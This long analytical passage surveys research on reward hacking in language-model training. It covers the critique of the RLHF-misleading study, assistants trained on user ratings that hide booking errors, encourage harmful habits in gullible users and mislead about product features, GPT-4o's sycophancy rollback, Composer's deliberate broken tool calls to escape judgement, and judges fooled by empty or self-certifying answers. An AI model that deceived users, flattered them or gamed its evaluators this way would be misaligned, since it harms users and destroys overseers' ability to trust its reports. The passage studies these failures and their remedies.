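Wen and colleagues presented the paper at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, and people often cite it for the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The strongest challenge to that claim came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR's 2026 blog track. They had planned to build on Wen and colleagues' work and began by running its published code.

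Their first runs matched the original pattern, with the training reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. The published starting model already chose B 88.5% of the time. Looking for the cause, they found that the code cut each story to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage, although Llama 2 can take in 4,096.

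Chandna and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for about 86 to 88% of the questions. GPT-4o is not a perfect judge, but it chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time when it had the full story.

This left the policy little room to improve. It started at about 52%, and if it got every answerable question right and guessed on the remaining 88%, it would score 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 56%, or more if the wording of the options contained clues. This makes it much less surprising that training hardly improved correctness on the reading task. The run trained on *R*\* could still improve a little, from the answerable questions or from clues in the options.

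The reward models had even less information. They scored the policy's answers from the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story. The task-specific model had also learned to score without the story. Neither model could check whether a quotation was real, so both had to reward arguments for how they sounded. A policy that sees only the opening of a story has to invent any quotation from the rest, and these reward models could not penalise it for that.

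Chandna and colleagues object that the paper does not mention these choices. A table in the paper's appendix does list the task-specific reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them. But the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader could not have worked out from the table what each model actually received.

### The corrected run

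Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and made three changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before choosing an answer and the reward model could identify which quotations appeared in the story.

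In the corrected run, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The critique's appendix also reports a large gain for the corrected run, but gives the figures as 36% and 70% without explaining the difference. Guessing would score higher than 36%, so that figure may count unfinished answers as wrong.

Another run kept the new model and prompts but cut the story again for the policy and withheld it from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, which is good evidence that most of the gain in the corrected run came from having the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking in this experiment as training reward rising while accuracy falls, so by their definition this run showed none, even though the story had not been restored.

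That result doesn't fit their statement that the missing information alone caused the reward hacking. The new model or the new prompts must also have made some difference, but they did not test those separately. Their definition is also narrower than the question Wen and colleagues asked. A policy whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments become more persuasive would not meet the definition, but it could still raise people's false approval rate. Only another study with human evaluators could rule this out.

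### Whether the missing information was realistic

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information on purpose. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate supervision by people, who in practice can't check every answer against a long article. They also pointed out that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. The largest AI companies may have enough computing power to avoid this, but many others do not.

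They also defended calling the behaviour unintended. They had chosen flawed rewards on purpose, but had neither instructed the policy to mislead anyone nor directly rewarded it for doing so. They described the experiment as a "model organism", a system built to show a problem so that researchers can study it.

The task-specific reward model had less to check answers against than a hurried reader does, because it had neither the passage nor a tool for verifying quotations. The evaluators in this study had the passage in front of them and could search it for a suspicious quotation. The people whose verdicts trained the reward model used a tool in the earlier debate study that marked which quotations were genuine. The argument that this setup is realistic still has some force, since developers do train on judgements from people who have not read everything, and the evaluators could not read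 a full passage in three minutes.

Shortening the story that the policy sees is harder to defend as realistic. No developer would want to train a model on questions it can't answer, though this does happen by accident, as with the impossible image tasks used to train the office-work model described earlier. The paper called its method a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with studies that induce misleading behaviour on purpose. Deliberately weakening a model to study how it misbehaves is a legitimate experiment, but most readers wouldn't have expected one from that description.

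### How much of the result still stands

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human measurements and found no fault in how the evaluators worked, so those measurements remain valid. The policies from the original training did persuade people to accept more wrong answers to the same questions. The original study therefore passes all three tests for a documented case, and the benchmarks' own answers and unit tests serve as the independent check.

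The reading results are much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF. In the setting that Chandna and colleagues corrected, training taught the policy to answer better. They did not rerun the setting with the task-specific reward model, partly because each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. That reward model had the same gap, so they reasonably expect the same problem there, but the size of the correction is unknown. More than a quarter of the corrected policy's answers are still wrong, and nobody has yet measured how often people would approve them.

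The programming result has held up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly 30 to 35% of cases and limited each program to 384 tokens. They suggest that the limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs and the missing text may have encouraged complicated ones. They would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the training. In most cases, the policy saw the whole problem description and could have learned to solve the problem.

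The reward for programs was artificial, though. Wen and colleagues designed it to resemble the tests that their evaluators wrote, so programs trained on it unsurprisingly passed such tests. A developer who had all 34 tests would normally use them, and the run trained on *R*\* shows that this largely avoids the problem. The result applies best to work where nobody has a thorough set of tests and people accept or reject programs after a few quick trials.

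Chandna and colleagues object to using this experiment to measure how often standard training rewards a model for misleading people. They accept that training on human approval can do this, and note that it has happened in deployed products that learned from the ratings of users rather than paid evaluators.

### When neither the policy nor the judge has the facts

The 2017 gripper could have succeeded legitimately by grasping the object. In the original reading experiment, the policy had no legitimate way to succeed on most questions. The reward model also could not distinguish informed answers from invented ones, so training could improve only how the arguments sounded.

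To see the difference between the two gaps, suppose a judge approves 40% of arguments that contain no quotation. When it doesn't have the story, it approves 70% of arguments with a quotation, whether the quotation is real or invented. When it has the story, it approves 80% of arguments with a real quotation and 10% of those with an invented one.

| | Judge without the story | Judge with the story |
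|---|---|---|
| Policy without the story | Invented quotation 70%, no quotation 40% | Invented quotation 10%, no quotation 40% |
| Policy with the story | Real quotation 70%, invented quotation 70%, no quotation 40% | Real quotation 80%, invented quotation 10%, no quotation 40% |

When neither the judge nor the policy has the story, inventing a quotation raises the approval rate by 30 points, and choosing the right answer adds nothing. If only the judge has the story, inventing quotations lowers the approval rate, so training should remove them, but the policy still has to guess. If only the policy has it, the policy can find the correct answer, but doing so doesn't raise the approval rate. The policy may then settle on inventing quotations if that is easier, as in the cup example. Finding the real evidence gets the highest approval rate only when both have the story.

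The original reading runs correspond roughly to the top left of this table and the corrected run to the bottom right. Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both the policy and the reward model, and in a further run they removed it from both. Their results therefore don't show how much each gap contributed. Two more runs, one giving the story only to the policy and the other only to the reward model, would separate the two effects.

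A developer can look for both gaps before training. For the policy, the check that Chandna and colleagues used works well. The developer gives a capable model or person exactly the input that the policy will receive and counts how many tasks they can do. For the judge, the developer can write equally polished arguments for a correct answer and an incorrect one, then check whether the judge scores the correct answer higher. Letting the policy reply that the passage doesn't contain the answer would also help, but the judge would need the passage to reward that reply only when it is correct.

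## Assistants rewarded for what users believe at the time

The evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues could search the passage or run the program, but a chat assistant's user often has only the assistant's messages to judge by. The assistant may call a booking service or recommend a purchase, and the user may rate the reply before learning the outcome. Companies value these ratings because they are free and come from the product's actual users. But a rating given at the end of a conversation can only reflect what the user believes at that point.

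### A booking error that the user cannot see

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained assistants on user ratings in four kinds of conversation. Language models simulated all the users, writing their messages and giving the ratings.

In the booking conversations, a user asks for help with a flight, a hotel, a restaurant or an event. One user wants three tickets to the musical *Hamilton*. The assistant asks for the date and theatre, then calls a booking tool. The tool returns a database connection error and an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. The user does not see the tool call or its output, and the assistant has to write the next message.

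The starting policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. Each round of further training had four steps:

1. The current policy held a batch of conversations with simulated users.
2. Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompted to take the user's point of view, rated the assistant's messages from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
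4. An algorithm called KTO made the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely.

The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest rating, as a developer probably would.

Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so training made it stop mentioning it. Sometimes the assistant said that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or it asked for more details as if it had never called the tool.

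The paper gives the before-and-after rates only in graphs. Williams and colleagues say that the starting model was almost entirely unproblematic in this setting, and that the harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. They found similar increases with three sizes of Gemma 2, another model family, up to 27 billion parameters.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in this setup are relative, which may help explain the speed. Even if every assistant in the first batch admits the error, some admissions will be vaguer than others and get better ratings. Those become the positive examples, so the next batch starts from the vaguer admissions.

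The experiment passes all three tests for a documented case, as long as a simulated user counts as an evaluator. Training on ratings produced the behaviour, the ratings rose, and the tool's error message shows that no booking took place. But the tool failed every time, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, so the assistant could never earn a good rating by making a real booking. With a tool that usually worked, false confirmations would be rarer, although they would still earn better ratings than admitting the failure whenever the tool failed.

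### Singling out the users who reward bad advice

No user can see a hidden tool error, but many users who ask a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or smoking would prefer sound advice to encouragement. In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the simulated users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the assistant for supporting a harmful habit. The assistant received a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist.

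Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everybody else appropriate advice.

To see why such a small group can matter, suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while all other users rate encouragement 2 and sound advice 8.

| What the assistant does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.94 |
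| Encourages everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 |
| Encourages only gameable users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02 |

Targeting gets the highest average rating, but only by 0.08 points, which a developer watching the overall rating might easily miss. The training signal is much stronger. If all conversations are ranked together, sound advice to gameable users falls in the bottom sixteenth and makes up about a third of the negative examples (2% out of 6.25%), while any encouragement those users receive ranks at the top.

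The assistant learned to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, the groups differed only in favourite colour, and the assistant learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the assistant could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Half of the users were gameable in these variations, so the results don't show how well the assistant would find a rare group from such weak clues.

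The researchers also had a therapy assistant write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. In that reasoning, the assistant almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often it also expressed a willingness to manipulate them. This suggests an aim more strongly than anything in the gripper's behaviour does. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about intent.

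### Remedies that changed the form of the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the data, but it improved the assistants' scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). Even without the added data, most of the harmful assistants scored about the same on these tests as they had before training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores didn't change at all. An assistant that misbehaves with one user in 50 will look normal on a test that doesn't include that kind of user.

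They also had GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training, even if the simulated user had liked the replies. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

Filtering could stop the false confirmations in the booking conversations, but the assistant then learned to steer users away from booking. A user who receives a false confirmation will probably find out eventually, whereas someone who is talked out of a trip may never learn that the tool failed. The judge also had more trouble recognising this behaviour. A travel assistant can reasonably ask about the weather, and the question is misleading only because the assistant hasn't mentioned the error.

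A simpler remedy would be to show the user the tool's result, or to have the program generate confirmations directly from the booking record. Either would let the user see whether the booking had been made, as a second camera would have let evaluators see whether the gripper had grasped the object. Williams and colleagues did not test either remedy.

### Product features that the customer cannot check

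An assistant can also mislead a user about a fact it has been given. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that helped a customer choose among three products. This is a different group from the one behind Robometer. The assistant had a table of the products' features, and the customer could see at most the prices. The feedback was simulated here too. Llama-3.1-70B, a larger language model, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations immediately after deciding what to buy. About 10,000 of these comparisons served as training data.

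A second paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how the training had changed the assistants' claims. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning speech produced without regard to whether it is true. The researchers took 1,200 shopping scenarios and made three versions of each, in which the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or had no information listed about it. A language model then classified what the assistant said about that feature.

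| What the assistant's table showed | Llama-3-8B said the feature was present, before and after | Llama-2-7B said the feature was present, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5%, 97.8% | 76.5%, 94.5% |
| No information | 20.9%, 84.5% | 22.3%, 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8%, 67.9% | 18.8%, 70.9% |

Training made a "yes" from Llama-3-8B much less reliable for customers. The three versions were equally common, so before training a "yes" was right 87.5 / (87.5 + 20.9 + 11.8) = 73% of the time. After training it was right 97.8 / (97.8 + 84.5 + 67.9) = 39% of the time. A customer who ignored the assistant and always guessed "yes" would be right 33% of the time.

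The training might have damaged the assistant's grasp of the facts. To check, Liang and colleagues also asked the model multiple-choice questions about its information and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between that probability and what the assistant claimed. The index is near 0 when the claims follow the model's own estimates and near 1 when the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285 after training. They conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting what its table said, rather than lost track of it. Answers to multiple-choice questions are an indirect measure of what a model represents, but the result does count against simple confusion.

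Some of the misleading replies contained no outright false claim. In one example, a customer needs a television with an OLED screen, and the table doesn't give the screen type for two of the three models. Before training, the assistant said so. After training, it said those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours, which are well-known selling points of OLED.

Liang and colleagues found that "paltering", their term for making true but misleading statements, became both more common and more harmful to users after training. A fact-checker who looked only for false sentences would miss much of this harm. They scored each purchase decision from −1, for a product without the required feature, to 1, for the cheapest product that had it, with 0 for buying nothing. Before training, paltering was associated with a score 0.49 lower, after controlling for the other kinds of misleading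 language. After training, the difference was 0.89.

### Asking for the rating after the outcome

Liang and colleagues also tested their shopping assistants on 200 real people. Participants received a requirement, asked the assistant questions from a fixed list, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

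Half of the participants used an assistant trained on immediate ratings. The others used one trained on feedback that a simulated customer gave after learning the outcome of the purchase.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once buyers knew the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
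| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would see almost no difference between these assistants. The purchase scores show that people would have done better to buy nothing than to use the first assistant. The study covers only ten scenarios with prepared replies, but it is the best evidence here that real people approve of such answers. The simulated customers had made much the same mistakes as the real ones.

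The delayed rating works because it removes the reward for raising false hopes. Suppose no product has the required feature, and a false "yes" makes the customer 90% sure that the cheapest one does. Under the purchase scores above, the customer's expected score from buying it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest "no" leads to no purchase and a score of 0, so the lie gets the better immediate rating. If the customer instead rates the assistant after seeing the outcome, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0.

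In training, a language model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that somewhat inaccurate simulations can still help, provided the assistant's reply doesn't influence them. An inaccurate simulation adds errors, but the assistant can't improve the simulated product by praising it. The method is harder to apply to advice whose effects take months to appear or depend on many later decisions.

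### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involving real users is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it the following Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, described the updated model's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May.

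According to that second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI also thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable replies.

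Before release, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

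The user trial was a poor check on this update. OpenAI says it looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns in such trials, but thumbs ratings had also helped train the model. Ziegler and colleagues had warned about much the same overlap between training and evaluation. The expert testers used a different standard, so their unease, though vague, was more informative than it seemed.

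OpenAI monitored early use and feedback, and the problem was clear within two days of the full release. Users were also posting examples. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, highlighted a Reddit post by someone who had proposed selling literal "shit on a stick". The post said that ChatGPT had called the idea genius and recommended investing $30,000. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full return to the older version, which took about 24 hours.

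OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which resembles the delayed rating in the shopping study.

The update does not fully meet the three tests for a documented case. The evidence linking it to feedback is OpenAI's own early assessment of several simultaneous changes, and the company published no comparison with the thumbs signal removed. Users approved of the model in the trial, but OpenAI did not say which replies they liked. The third test is the hardest to apply, because someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan or a quarrel hasn't set a task with a checkable result. The Reddit example is obviously bad advice, but nobody has published a count of how often users approved advice that a later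 check found harmful. The incident is still good evidence that user approval can rise while a product gets worse by its developer's own standards.

### Hearts, farewells and broken tool calls

Two other companies have published more detail about training on live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training Meta's chatbot on the hearts that users can add to its replies. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million real prompts each.

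| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The most strongly trained version began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in every turn. This failure is easy to spot but accounts for little of the gain. If each extra "bye" doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the extra 2.1% of replies would add about 0.002 percentage points to the heart rate, out of a total rise of 0.028 points. Han and colleagues think most of the change came from a more cheerful tone.

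Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, but the model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones. A developer can therefore predict user approval accurately without learning whether the answers are true. The study documents reward hacking, but it did not measure how often users gave hearts to wrong answers.

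In 2026 the software company Cursor described a faster version of this loop for Composer, its coding assistant. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained model every five hours. In two of the resulting failures, Composer avoided being judged at all.

The first came from discarding any attempt in which the assistant made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. An assistant with a 20% chance of success can expect 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 from trying, but 0 from a broken call that removes the attempt from the data. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

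Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Clarifying questions, like the booking assistant's doubts about the weather, are often useful, so overuse is hard to recognise in a single conversation. Cursor noticed that the overall rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because people trying to finish their work will notice it. This is plausible for code, which users can run. Cursor also measures whether an edit is still in the project later. The argument is less convincing for advice or emotional support, where users may have nothing similar to check.

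### How much user ratings explain

Two studies from late 2026 complicate the explanation that GPT-4o flattered users simply because users prefer flattery and training passes this on. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies. In Chatbot Arena, where the votes come from real users, the preferred reply agreed more with the user in 28.4% of comparisons and less in 19.8%, and the rest were ties. Much of this preference was for agreement with correct claims, but for moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the gap in favour of agreement grew to 23.4 points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, the corresponding gap was −2.3 points, a slight preference for less agreement, so the people choosing and their instructions matter a lot.

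As with the copied summaries, training can still greatly amplify a weak preference. Excluding ties, Arena users chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(28.4 / 19.8) = 0.36. If a model starts out giving agreeable replies 10% of the time, and replies differ in no other way, the formula from the drawer study predicts that training would raise that share to 14% with a penalty weight of β = 1 and to about 80% with β = 0.1. Real replies differ in many other ways, so these figures only illustrate how much the result depends on the strength of training.

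*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through the training stages of fully open models and concludes that most of it arises in the earlier stages, when a model learns to predict text and then to imitate example answers. That may well explain why assistants are sycophantic in general, but it explains less about a sudden change between two versions of GPT-4o, since OpenAI describes these updates as new rounds of the training that follows text prediction. Those rounds include imitation of example answers as well as reinforcement learning, however, so users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have been the main cause.

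Neither study examines what happens to users after they give a rating. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) comes closer. It used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, all from one week in December 2025, for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The model found severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, most often because the assistant had validated what the user already thought.

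In the study's data on thumbs ratings, conversations with this kind of potential scored better than the baseline. Scores fell below the baseline when users had acted on the advice in ways that didn't fit their own values, but not when users had adopted false beliefs. These are correlations, and they don't show that anyone trained a model on the ratings. They do suggest that waiting for the outcome before asking for a rating has limits, because a user who still holds the false belief has no reason to change the rating.

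## Answers that satisfy an automated judge

Users rate few replies and paid evaluators are slow, so developers often have a judge model score a policy's answers. A judge model can read every answer in full, and sometimes it also has the correct answer. The evaluators in most of the earlier cases lacked some information, but several of the judges below approved failures even though they had all the information they needed.

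### What the judge receives and returns

In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads a question *q*, the policy's response *o* and a correct reference answer *a*\*. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as

*J*(*q*, *a*\*, *o*) → {YES, NO},

where YES earns the policy a reward of 1 and NO earns 0. This helps when a correct answer can take many forms, because a program looking for an exact match might reject "one half" when the reference is "0.5". For tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing an essay, the judge may give a score or check the response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria.

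The judge is a language model, and it predicts its verdict from a prompt that contains the whole response. Anything in the response can therefore shift the verdict, including its length, its headings and any sentence about how good it is. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the score as

score = true quality + *B* + noise,

where *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that vouch for themselves. Noise averages out over many attempts, but *B* doesn't. A policy can therefore raise its average score by improving its answers or by increasing *B*.

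Even a slight bias in the judge can produce a strong training signal. GRPO, a common training algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight answers are equally good, and four of them end by announcing that they meet every requirement. If the judge gives those four 7.5 and the others 7.4, the average is 7.45 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The adjusted scores are then +1 and −1, the same as if the judge had given 9 and 1.

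### A training run that ended in "Thought process:"

Zhao and colleagues found their case when a training run went wrong. They were training the language model Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Qwen2.5-7B's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its behaviour changed sharply.

The researchers then gave the trained policy about 5,000 other questions. In 94% of its responses it wrote only "Thought Process:", and in another 3% only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the rest were similar openings with nothing after them. The judge rated about 90% of these responses correct. None of them answered the question, so the judge's false approval rate was also roughly 90%.

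A policy that gets 90% approval for an empty opening has little incentive to solve anything. If it could answer 40% of the questions correctly and the judge marked real attempts perfectly, its average reward would be 0.4 for trying and 0.9 for stopping after the opening. Trying would give a higher reward only if the policy answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

The case passes all three tests for learned false success, and anyone who reads the responses can see that they contain no answer. The evidence comes from only one run, but the record includes the training settings and the distribution of the final responses.

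Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution". The table shows the average share of these responses that each judge accepted, and its agreement with people on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Accepted, grade-school arithmetic | Accepted, competition mathematics | Accepted, all five question sets | Agreement with people |
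|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 0.80 |
| LLaMA3-70B | 83.4% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than a smaller Qwen2.5 model did, but accepted empty responses about five times as often. The agreement test used ordinary attempts at the questions, so it couldn't show how a judge would treat a response that no ordinary model gives. Robometer, which scored robots from video, had passed its accuracy check for a similar reason.

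Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges accept a colon as the answer to an arithmetic problem because they solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own solution, ignoring the response. In support of this, removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 54.0% to zero on competition problems. But on a set of general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. LLaMA3-70B also accepted most empty responses to competition problems, though it probably couldn't solve many of those problems, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

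Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's overall acceptance rate to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's to 40.4%.

Retraining the judge worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained a new judge from Qwen2.5-7B. It accepted the ten empty responses 0.1% of the time, though none had appeared in its training data, and its agreement with people was 0.90. These tests used a fixed list of responses. Training a policy against the new judge would be a harder test, because the policy could search for responses that are not on the list.

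### A number written above the turtles

In an earlier case, described in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts. The vision-language model LLaVA described each image, and a formula set the reward by measuring how much of the prompt's meaning appeared in the description.

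This often worked. The starting model never succeeded with the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", for example, but training on many animals and activities together made the images match their prompts much more closely. The images also became more cartoon-like, perhaps partly because simple drawings were easier for LLaVA to recognise.

When prompts specified a number of animals, the model learned to write an approximation of that number in the image. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. Vision-language models often treat text in an image as information about its contents. If LLaVA's description mentioned six turtles, it matched the prompt equally well whether LLaVA got the number from the animals or the caption.

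The words did not need to be spelled correctly, and writing them was presumably easier than drawing exactly six turtles. Covering any writing before LLaVA saw the image would have removed this shortcut, but Black and colleagues did not test a remedy. They hand-picked the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate and used it for the images they showed as results.

An appendix shows a few images but doesn't include LLaVA's scores for them or how often the model wrote numbers. These images show that the behaviour occurred, but not how much it contributed to the reward.

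### Policies that certify their own answers

The writing above the turtles amounts to a false label on the picture. A text policy can label its work much more easily by adding a sentence that says the answer follows the instructions.

In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) observed this while comparing reward models. They started every run from the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained it with GRPO on about 21,600 prompts. One of the reward models, Rubric-ARM, writes criteria for an instruction and then decides which of two responses meets them better.

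The policy trained with Rubric-ARM learned to state in its responses that it had followed the instructions. On MulDimIF, a test of following detailed instructions, 228 of its 1,200 responses contained such a statement, up from 14 before training. It also failed 63% of the capitalisation constraints, up from 4%. Programs could check these constraints, so identifying the failures did not require another judge's opinion.

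Liu and Wang also trained policies with their own reward model, ReVeR. Its judge scores each response separately and can run a short Python program to check countable requirements, such as a word limit. They tested two versions, which use the same judge but different models to write the criteria.

| Reward model used in training | Responses stating compliance, of 1,200 | Capitalisation constraints failed | Overall MulDimIF accuracy |
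|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 14 | 4% | 51.7% |
| Rubric-RM, reads only | 47 | 34% | 51.3% |
| Rubric-ARM, reads only | 228 | 63% | 39.3% |
| ReVeR, first version | 20 | 7% | 58.7% |
| ReVeR, second version | 25 | 4% | 55.6% |

In one example, an instruction asked for a response with at least 15 occurrences of the letter *p*. One response had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR counted the letters with a program, and its judge chose the first response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, which judged by reading, chose the second in all six of its comparisons, even though it had written the same rule.

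ReVeR also gives such rules priority when it calculates the reward:

reward = number of strict rules satisfied + (sum of quality scores) / (101 × number of quality criteria).

Each quality score runs from 0 to 100, so the second part is always less than 1. Polish therefore can't make up for breaking one more strict rule than another response. Claiming to follow the rules can't change a program's count either, although it might still influence the judge on criteria it has to assess by reading.

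The statements may have caused some of the failures directly. If a response must be entirely in lowercase, a closing sentence that begins with a capital letter breaks the rule it claims to have followed. Results on IFEval, another instruction test, support this. Under strict scoring, the Rubric-ARM policy satisfied all the instructions in 63.4% of prompts, compared with 72.1% for the starting policy. A looser version also checks each response with its first line, last line or emphasis marks removed. Under that version, the Rubric-ARM policy scored 75.4% and the starting policy 74.5%. Most of the drop under strict scoring therefore came from material the policy had added around its answers.

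Statements of compliance can't explain all the failures, though. The Rubric-RM policy made far fewer such statements and still failed 34% of the capitalisation constraints. Both policies had also started opening more responses with headings or bold text, which could break some of the same rules.

A chat benchmark would not have revealed the problem. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares responses with those of a baseline model, the Rubric-ARM policy scored 62.0, up from 52.9. After adjustment for style, such as length and formatting, the gain shrank from 9.1 points to 2.5.

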